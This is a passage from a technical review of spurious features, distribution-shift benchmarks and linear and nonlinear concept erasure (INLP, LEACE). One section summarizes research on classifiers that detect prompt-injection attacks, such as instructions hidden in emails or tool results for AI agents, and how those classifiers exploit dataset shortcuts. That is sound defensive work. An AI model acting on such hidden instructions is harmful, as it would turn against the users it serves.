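Here $U$ is a context, and $X$ has context-dependent validity. The useful response is to recover $U$ rather than discard $X$. In a simulation of this kind by Reddy and colleagues, IRM and two other robust methods learned the wrong direction, as did ordinary regression. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its average, corrected this. Adding another variable correlated with $U$ improved predictions further. In the example above, the average of $X$ equals $U$, so a model given both $X$ and its average can predict $Y$ exactly.

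This plausibly explains why non-causal columns helped in all those tables. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, whose eligibility rules vary by state. A column that has no effect on eligibility may still indicate which rules apply, and deleting it would make the remaining columns harder to interpret. They also prove that under such shifts, a representation that keeps only invariant relations can't capture all the available information about the target. Proxies offer limited protection, though, because a proxy's own link to the hidden cause may break in a new environment. The recommendation also assumes that the environment carries no sensitive information, since a model that infers a person's group to interpret other features may treat people unfairly.

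### How much data it takes to choose

Theories of invariance usually assume unlimited data, and with small samples even a justified removal can work poorly. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses colored digits to compare IRM and ERM with a model that sees only gray images and so can't use color. With 500 training examples, the gray model scored 82.0% in the new environment, IRM 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000, they scored 93.0%, 91.0% and 90.0%. IRM's gap to the gray model shrank from 10 points to 2, and its lead over ERM from 3 points to 1.

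A few labeled examples from the new environment can help decide which features to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, a model that predicts skin cancer is moved from one patient population to another. The causes of the disease should remain valid predictors, but one of its symptoms may not. The developer uses plentiful data from the old population to train one candidate model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the symptom. The developer also has $n$ labeled patients from the new population.

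Let $\Delta$ be the difference in squared error between the best candidate and the next best in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove that with $N$ candidates and enough old data, a careful procedure can exploit the best one if, up to constants,

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log N}{n}.$$

When the difference is smaller than this, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited old data. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new patients may require a difference of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.01 would then require 10,000 labeled patients instead of 100.

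In their linear causal models, large shifts produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot. They give two reasons why ordinary training often does better in practice. The available environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly in the environment where people use the model.

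The 75% and 90% features behave similarly, although their labels are categories rather than numbers. If the cases in the new environment are all ordinary or all inverted, ten labeled examples are nearly always enough to tell which, because a feature that is right 90% of the time has less than a 0.2% chance of being right in five or fewer of ten cases. If 20% of the cases are inverted, the unstable feature is right 74% of the time and the stable one 75%. Telling them apart would then take more than 10,000 labeled examples, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only one percentage point.

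## What distribution-shift benchmarks can show

Developers rarely have labeled data from every place where people will use a model, so they often rely on distribution-shift benchmarks, which are public test sets that differ from the training data. The choice of benchmark affects which features look like shortcuts, because a feature that fails on one can be useful on another.

### Inverted, balanced and field tests

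An inverted test reverses the usual link between a feature and the label. A balanced test pairs the feature equally often with every label, so the feature alone gives no information about the label. A field test uses data from a new hospital, website or year without altering the link found there.

An invented example with "not" shows how much the results can differ. Suppose that in ordinary use, 70% of the pairs with "not" are contradictions because the premise entails the rest of the hypothesis, 20% are neutral because the premise leaves the rest open, and 10% are entailments because the premise contradicts the rest. The balanced test contains a third of each. The inverted test contains no contradictions and equal numbers of neutral and entailment pairs.

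| What the model does with "not" | Ordinary use | Balanced test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "contradiction" | 70% | 33% | 0% |
| Ignores the word | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Uses it correctly, except when the right answer is entailment | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| Uses it correctly in every pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The inverted test identifies the model that always answers "contradiction". But a model that ignores "not" and one that nearly always interprets it correctly get the same score, although they are 70 points apart in ordinary use. The test contains no pairs in which "not" produces a contradiction, so every answer based on the usual link between the two is an error, and a model gets no credit for cases where that link leads to the right answer.

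The balanced test does give this credit and also penalizes the blanket rule. But it gives rare and common contexts equal weight, so its scores don't estimate accuracy in use unless someone reweights the contexts by how often they occur. A field test with the ordinary mix of contexts estimates that accuracy, but a score of 70% wouldn't show that the model was following a single crude rule.

A test that inverts the usual link between a feature and the label doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the feature where that link holds. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), color agreed with the label in 98% of the training cases and 2% of the test cases. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 14% on the test, while a predictor that used only shape scored about 85%. On the training cases, however, ERM scored close to 99%, about 14 points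 higher than the shape-only predictor. On these figures, dropping color improves overall accuracy only if more than about one case in six is inverted. Similarly, a test made up only of misleading images would not have shown the loss on ordinary images that *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports.

The result of an inverted test also depends on whether the training data contain any sign of the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a domain to the colored digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to test IRM. When the added domain had the usual colors, accuracy on the reversed domain was far below accuracy on the others, but the gap was much smaller when the added domain had mostly reversed colors.

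### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with new domains, but had tested them on different datasets and tuned them differently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed. Its first version had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, such as sketches, and trained on the rest, such as photographs and cartoons. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

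No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than about one point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which discusses a later version with 14 algorithms, attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. However, the averages do not show one large difference, which depends on the data the researchers used to choose each algorithm's settings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

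| Data for choosing the settings | Colored digits, ERM / IRM | All seven datasets, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0 / 51.8 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| One training domain left out at a time | 34.2 / 36.3 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 / 70.2 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

IRM clearly leads on the colored digits only when the settings are chosen using data from the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as a valid way to run a benchmark. Choosing them using held-out examples from the training domains presumably favors settings that make the model use color, because color predicts well there. A developer who doesn't know whether a shortcut will reverse has the same difficulty choosing how strongly to penalize it.

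The colored digits are also the only dataset of the seven in which the relation between input and label changes. In the others, the pictures look different from one domain to the next, but a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog". IRM's failure to outperform other methods on sketches and rotated digits is therefore weak evidence about features whose relation to the label changes. It is compatible with IRM's large gains in controlled experiments where the shortcut did reverse.

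Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, wanted shifts that occur in practice. They assembled ten datasets, including photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, tissue slides from five hospitals and product reviews by 2,586 Amazon users. They describe both the training and the test data as mixtures of domains,

$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of the data in domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. In some of the datasets, the test domains are new, as when a model trained on some hospitals meets another. In others, only the shares change, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain. CivilComments, the collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, is of this kind, and its domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention.

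A benchmark's domains, such as hospitals or Amazon users, usually don't match the contexts that give a feature its meaning. The same Amazon reviewer, for example, can use "not" in opposite ways in two sentences. Separate scores for each domain therefore may not show where the feature helps and where it misleads.

Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten WILDS datasets, and existing specialized methods did not eliminate the drop. But Koh and colleagues had selected the datasets for such drops, and they left out others, including Yelp reviews from new users and later years, because the shift did little harm. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can be harmful, but it does not measure how often they are.

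Specialized methods have since done better on benchmarks built around a known misleading cue. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that uses a few unlabeled examples from the test domain. The method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on the colored digits, while some competing methods did worse than ERM.

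### When both accuracies rise together

On many benchmarks, the models most accurate on data like the training data are also the most accurate on the shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line," and some have taken it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't test for shortcuts, and that most popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts.

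With the 75% and 90% features, for example, both accuracies favor the model that follows the 90% feature as long as that feature is still right more than 75% of the time in the test data. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo show more generally that a shifted test is reliable if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes weak enough compared with the noise, and that accuracy on the line then disappears.

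In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Koyejo describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is good evidence of a collapsed lung in an archive of treated patients, but new patients, who most need the diagnosis, don't have one yet. Using the tube would also raise a model's score on a second archive of treated patients, so that archive would be a poor test of this weakness.

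Accuracy on the line therefore shows that using shortcuts has not hurt overall accuracy under that particular shift, not that models ignore them. If the benchmark resembles the data people will use the model on, this is a reason to keep the feature, and choosing a test with a reversal instead assumes that reversals matter in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A test built this way at least uses a reversal that has happened.

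Overall accuracy can also hide harm to part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For CivilComments, a subset with a negative correlation contained about half of the 52,823 comments. For PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, such a subset contained only 6% of the shifted images.

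A search for a negative correlation may find one by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models the search had not used. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most often misclassified examples, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest examples. It is mostly unknown what the examples in them have in common. A feature that is valid only in some contexts could produce the negative correlation, because a model that made better use of the feature's usual meaning would be more accurate where that meaning holds and less accurate where it doesn't. Removing the feature would then raise accuracy on the selected subset but lower it on the remaining examples.

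Test sets can also share shortcuts with the training data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to find the answer to a question in a passage. To measure reliance on a shortcut, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they compared accuracy on SQuAD examples that the shortcut solves with accuracy on those it doesn't. They then checked whether other datasets ranked the models in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

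| Dataset for ranking the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five shifted datasets were much worse guides than ordinary SQuAD accuracy. A model trained on SearchQA instead lost about five times as much accuracy as a SQuAD-trained model on examples that the shortcuts don't solve. A model can therefore do well on SearchQA partly by using the shortcuts that the test should expose. The measure of reliance is also imperfect, because examples that a shortcut doesn't solve may be harder for other reasons.

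### Word overlap on HANS and on MNLI

HANS, the test built from templates in which word overlap is often misleading, also has this problem. Joshi and colleagues compared it with ordinary MNLI pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | HANS: entailment / non-entailment | MNLI pairs with high overlap: entailment / non-entailment |
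|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 / 12.9 | 96.4 / 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 / 56.2 | 97.1 / 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large appears to mistake overlap for entailment often on HANS but rarely on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to features that HANS introduces along with the misleading overlap. Changing the label while keeping the overlap fixed requires changing something else, such as the grammar. Many HANS pairs use passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") or adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"), which are rare in MNLI. A model may fail on these pairs because it hasn't learned the construction.

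Unfamiliar grammar is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, we would expect RoBERTa-large to make errors on both kinds of HANS pairs, but it gets 99.9% of the entailments right. It seems to fall back on overlap when it can't work out the grammar, so the 56.2% on HANS probably overstates its reliance on overlap in ordinary text. The 93.6% on MNLI probably understates that reliance, because a model can correctly label many pairs that break the overlap rule by using the negation rule that McCoy and colleagues also described.

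Balancing a dataset doesn't make a necessary feature behave like an irrelevant one. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on high-overlap pairs in which every label was equally common, then tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially on entailments, although overlap hadn't predicted the label in training. When they instead grouped the pairs by whether they ended in two exclamation marks, accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

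They suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, a model may need to know that "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week". With low overlap, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. An accuracy gap between examples with and without a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the feature as a shortcut.

### Sentence patterns as clues to the subject

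Larger and more recent models learn shortcuts of other kinds. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, examined links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject domain. They took facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a country or a film's genre, its own sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences, then tested each fact with its usual pattern and with one from another domain. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

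| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym result is the best evidence of a shortcut, because the model gave the same answers when the sentence had the opposite meaning. The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that it would not reveal the domain. A person could equally read such a sentence as asking for a birthplace or an occupation, and in training the pattern was the main clue to which one was meant. A model that followed this clue in the test might correctly answer a different question and be marked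 wrong. Outside this dataset too, the form of a question is often legitimate evidence of what kind of answer it needs.

The researchers also tested already trained models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. On a sentiment task with synonyms, accuracy fell from 0.85 in an example's own domain to 0.48 in another domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. But the researchers assigned a template to an example's own domain if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and to another domain if it had not. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close variant, so some of the drop results from how they assigned the domains. Of the three models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks.

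### Leaving out a whole dataset

A field test needs data from a source the model has never seen, and researchers can create one by holding back a whole dataset from training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in an email for an AI agent to read. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right just by recognizing the dataset.

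The classifiers were linear probes on language model activations. Fomin measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the gap between these two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

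To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features and retrained it without each dataset in turn. Let $w_j$ be the weight on feature $j$ with all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention value near 1 means the feature's weight never falls much, whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means the weight depends almost entirely on one dataset, and a negative value means it changes sign. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) met this definition, but the share depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

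Eight of the 14 shortcuts were "pure": they fired at similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts and mainly identified a dataset. The other six, called "context-dependent", fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they looked like good evidence. But their weights still fell sharply when a particular dataset was missing, in one case to 3% of the original value.

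The "context" in this category is the mix of training datasets, not the prompt, so such a feature doesn't necessarily have context-dependent validity in the sense used here. Low retention doesn't show that a feature is worthless. If only one dataset contains attacks through an agent's tools, a feature that detects these attacks may lose its weight when that dataset is left out. A feature's weight can also fall because a similar feature gets the weight instead.

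Attempts to remove the dataset signal support this caution. Setting the 14 shortcut features to zero changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered overall performance on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Performance rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails but fell by 34.4 points on one of attacks through tools. These directions therefore also contained evidence that the classifier needed to recognize some attacks.

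## How linear concept erasure works

To remove the dataset signal, Fomin had to choose which directions to delete from a model's activations. Concept erasure methods choose these directions systematically, using activation vectors labeled for a concept, such as whether a sentence contains a negation word or whether a biography describes a woman. Most of the theory is about preventing linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries, from recovering the concept.

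### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two classes, it takes these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors, and let $w$ be its weights.
2. Remove from every vector $x$ its component along $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\, w.$$

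3. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every input, which makes it useless. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

The vectors for which the weighted sum is zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives INLP its name. One round is rarely enough, because many directions can each contain part of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-associated and female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%, so INLP removed gender cues that those ten directions missed.

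But the classifier's direction may include more than the concept. Suppose a model represents each of four biographies as two numbers. The profession number is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the gender number is positive for women and negative for men.

| Biography | Original (profession, gender) | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
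| Female professor | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

The gender number alone is enough to identify everyone's gender, but a maximum-margin classifier uses the sum of both numbers because it picks the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. A boundary based on the gender number alone is 1 away from the female nurse and the male professor, while one based on the sum is 1.41 away from all four biographies.

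INLP therefore subtracts half the sum from each number. The profession number now depends on gender as well as profession, and it is 0 for two of the biographies. Women and men still have different averages, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the only direction left and makes every vector (0, 0).

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under ideal conditions, where the concept has its own features and a probe could predict it perfectly from them alone. A maximum-margin probe will still use task features if they separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary. Here those examples are the female nurse and the male professor, whose professions differ. The projection then mixes task and concept features, and later rounds can't separate them again. In an experiment on the inference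 dataset MNLI, removing negation with INLP eventually left a classifier guessing even though it hadn't used negation, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated.

Probes are also a poor test of whether removal has worked. If the labels for negation and contradiction match in 80% of examples, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy from features that encode only contradiction. Leftover negation features could produce the same score. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in adversarial removal, which trains a model to do its task while making a concept probe fail. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that already ignores the concept, since a sound method shouldn't make the classifier start using it.

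### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* replaces the trained probe with a condition on averages. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning every loss for which averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their two losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex. The theorem is that a representation $X$ linearly guards a concept $Z$ exactly when all the classes have the same mean vector:

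$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

To see why equal class means are sufficient, take any linear predictor. Its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing every vector in the class with that mean can't increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every example, so its original loss can't have been lower than that of the best constant predictor.

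Equal means are also necessary. With two classes, let $p$ be the share of class 1, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the class means. Start from the best constant guess under log loss, for which all the weights are zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the class means differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is not zero at the best constant predictor, so a small change in the weights gives a linear predictor with lower loss.

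The theorem explains why *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the class means guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also implies that an eraser has to remove at most $k-1$ directions for $k$ classes, because there are at most $k-1$ independent differences between their means. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class.

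### Whiten, project and undo the whitening

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE selects the one that changes the vectors least, among all edits that multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the data. Whitening rescales and mixes the entries so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction.
2. In the whitened space, find the directions that covary with the concept, and take each vector's component along them.
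3. Undo the whitening of this component and subtract the result from the original vector.

In a formula, this is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

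where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The fraction determines how far to move each vector, and $\delta$ determines the direction.

In the four biographies, the average is (0, 2) for women and (0, −2) for men, so $\delta$ involves only the gender number. LEACE's formula subtracts the sum of the two numbers from the gender number and leaves the profession number unchanged. A woman and a man in the same profession then have identical vectors. In this example, INLP and LEACE estimate gender from the same sum, but INLP changes both numbers to make the sum zero, while LEACE changes only the gender number.

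"Least change" refers to the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(X) - X\|^2.$$

In the example, the average squared distance is 4 for LEACE. Setting the gender number to zero would also make the means equal, but would increase the average squared distance to 5, and deleting both numbers would increase it to 6. LEACE does better than the first alternative because it replaces the gender number with a value predicted from the profession number, rather than with zero. The same edit minimizes the distance even if some directions count for more than others, as long as an inner product defines the distance.

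Even a small edit can remove information that a particular task needs. Once women and men have the same mean representation, any linear predictor, including one for profession, gives both groups the same average output. If the women in the data are more often nurses, LEACE has to remove some information about profession too.

Fitting LEACE requires concept labels, but applying it to new text doesn't. If the label of each new example is known, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make a smaller edit by shifting each class until its mean equals the overall mean. To erase a concept throughout a network, *LEACE* proposes working from the first layer to the last, fitting each layer's edit to the activations produced after the earlier layers have been edited. Fitting every edit to the original activations could fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

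### What equal means leave behind

Suppose each example is a single number. Half of class A lies at −1 and half at +1, all of class B lies at 0, and the classes are equally common. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged, and no linear predictor has a lower log loss than always guessing 50%. A nonlinear predictor can still separate the classes perfectly by using the absolute value, which is 1 for class A and 0 for class B.

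Even a simple threshold does better than chance. Answering "A" above 0.5 and "B" below it is right for all of B and half of A, or 75% overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A linear predictor whose log-odds for A are $4x - 2$ has the same boundary. It gives the right answer a probability of 88% at 0 and +1 but only 0.25% at −1, so its log loss is 1.60, compared with 0.69 for the constant guess. Any linear score that rises towards +1 has to fall towards −1, and the loss on one half of class A always cancels the gain on the other.

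A negation feature could have this structure. Suppose a model recorded the effect of "not" as +1 where it creates a contradiction, −1 where it removes one, and 0 for sentences without it. If the two effects were equally common, the feature would have the same mean in sentences with and without "not", so LEACE would leave it intact. A later layer could still use the feature to compute whether "not" was present and what it did.

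Real representations also retain nonlinear information about a concept after linear erasure. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP doesn't protect an attribute from nonlinear classifiers.

A linear probe can also find a concept within a subgroup when it can't find it in the full dataset. If women have a higher average than men on some number among nurses and a lower one among professors, the overall averages may be equal, but a linear probe trained only on nurses will find gender. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend training each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen occupation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests edited representations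 with a separate linear probe for each task class and with a nonlinear probe.

Weakening a direction without deleting it doesn't stop even a linear predictor from using it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a newly fitted linear predictor can compensate for shrunken coordinates with larger weights. If an edit divides a coordinate by ten, for example, the predictor can multiply its weight by ten.

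### Matching whole distributions

Density matching is an attempt to make the classes' entire distributions the same. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection that retains a chosen number of dimensions and makes the classes as similar as possible in them. They measure the remaining difference by the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

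Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one class, and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. The function $k$ measures similarity and falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If $k$ is Gaussian, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the classes at ±1 and 0, with $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, it is about 0.35, even though the classes have the same mean.

The method works better if LEACE first makes the means equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied this combination to BERT's representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios and retained 150 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by guessing. Retaining fewer dimensions usually makes the concept harder to recover but also removes more of the other information.

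In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erase concepts in stages. LEACE equalizes the classes' means, and another projection reduces the difference between their covariances. The authors then train a nonlinear probe to find what remains and make small edits to the vectors to weaken its prediction. Because each edit can expose information that the probe missed, they retrain it from scratch every eight rounds. They restrict each edit to directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary, to preserve other information.

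Such tests show only that particular probes fail. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give ideal conditions under which erasing a concept completely would remove nothing else. They train an encoder to produce an edited vector and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector and the concept label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the edited vector is statistically independent of the concept, it retains everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the remaining content is itself independent of the concept, which is false if, for example, the concept is gender and women in the data are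 more often nurses than men are. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did only a little harm. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training on a finite dataset will meet the ideal conditions.

### The most that perfect erasure can retain

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive if no predictor of any kind may recover the concept. Let $A$ be the concept, $X$ the original vector and $Z$ the edited one. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information $I(Z;A)$ is zero. The edited vector then satisfies

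$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

where $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the concept is known. The equality holds because the eraser uses only $X$, so knowing $A$ as well as $X$ provides no further information about $Z$. If the four biographies are equally common, $X$ contains two bits of information. One of them is gender, so at most one bit can remain. LEACE retains that whole bit here.

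The analysis assumes finitely many possible vectors, more vectors than classes, and no vector that occurs in two classes. An eraser can reach the limit if the vectors in each class have the same set of probabilities, in any order. It pairs each vector in one class with an equally probable vector in the other and gives both the same new value. If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the method has to assign some values at random and retains less than the limit. For real embeddings, the researchers have to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

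The limit is on the amount of information kept, regardless of whether that information is useful. Suppose 70% of the women are nurses and 70% of the men are professors. Because the two percentages match, an eraser can reach the limit of 0.88 bits, but only by representing female nurses the same way as male professors, and female professors the same way as male nurses. The edited vector then shows only whether a person has the more common profession for their gender. If there are as many women as men, this gives no information about which profession the person has.

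### Absent or no longer reported

A model can also stop outputting a feature that it still represents. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 numbers into four and then rebuilds them. Each input number is a feature that is present 10% of the time. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one line, so deleting that line removes both. The autoencoder outputs zero for a feature unless a weighted sum of the four compressed numbers, plus a constant called the bias, is positive.

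They suppressed B by training its output towards zero while keeping the compression fixed, then measured how well the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Averaged over 100 models, the AUC was 0.505 after suppression, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring a single number, the bias saved before suppression, raised it to 0.815, which suggests that the training had mostly hidden B below the output's threshold. At a detection threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

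A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. Replacing the suppressed output with the absolute value of its weighted sum plus bias increased it, but the AUC was only 0.159. The output was larger for inputs with only A than for inputs with only B.

The results differed when the compression could also change during suppression. The table gives the average AUC for 30 pairs of models. The tree probe is a nonlinear predictor that combines many decision trees.

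| Test for B after suppression | Compression fixed | Compression trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe of the four numbers | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Tree probe with added noise | 0.915 | 0.502 |

In the second column, B appears to be gone when tested by restoring the bias or using the linear probe, but the tree probe can still detect it. B is now a faint signal that a little noise can mask. Training only the other 15 outputs weakened B in much the same way, as long as B occurred in the inputs, because its contribution interfered with reconstructing the other features.

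With a smoother output function, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before, with an AUC of about 0.85.

Samanta and colleagues used tiny models with artificial inputs, and they don't establish that language models behave the same way. Restoring the bias also requires a copy of its old value. But the experiments clearly show that a feature can be present even when the output shows no sign of it or a linear probe fails to detect it.

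## What erasure removes besides the concept

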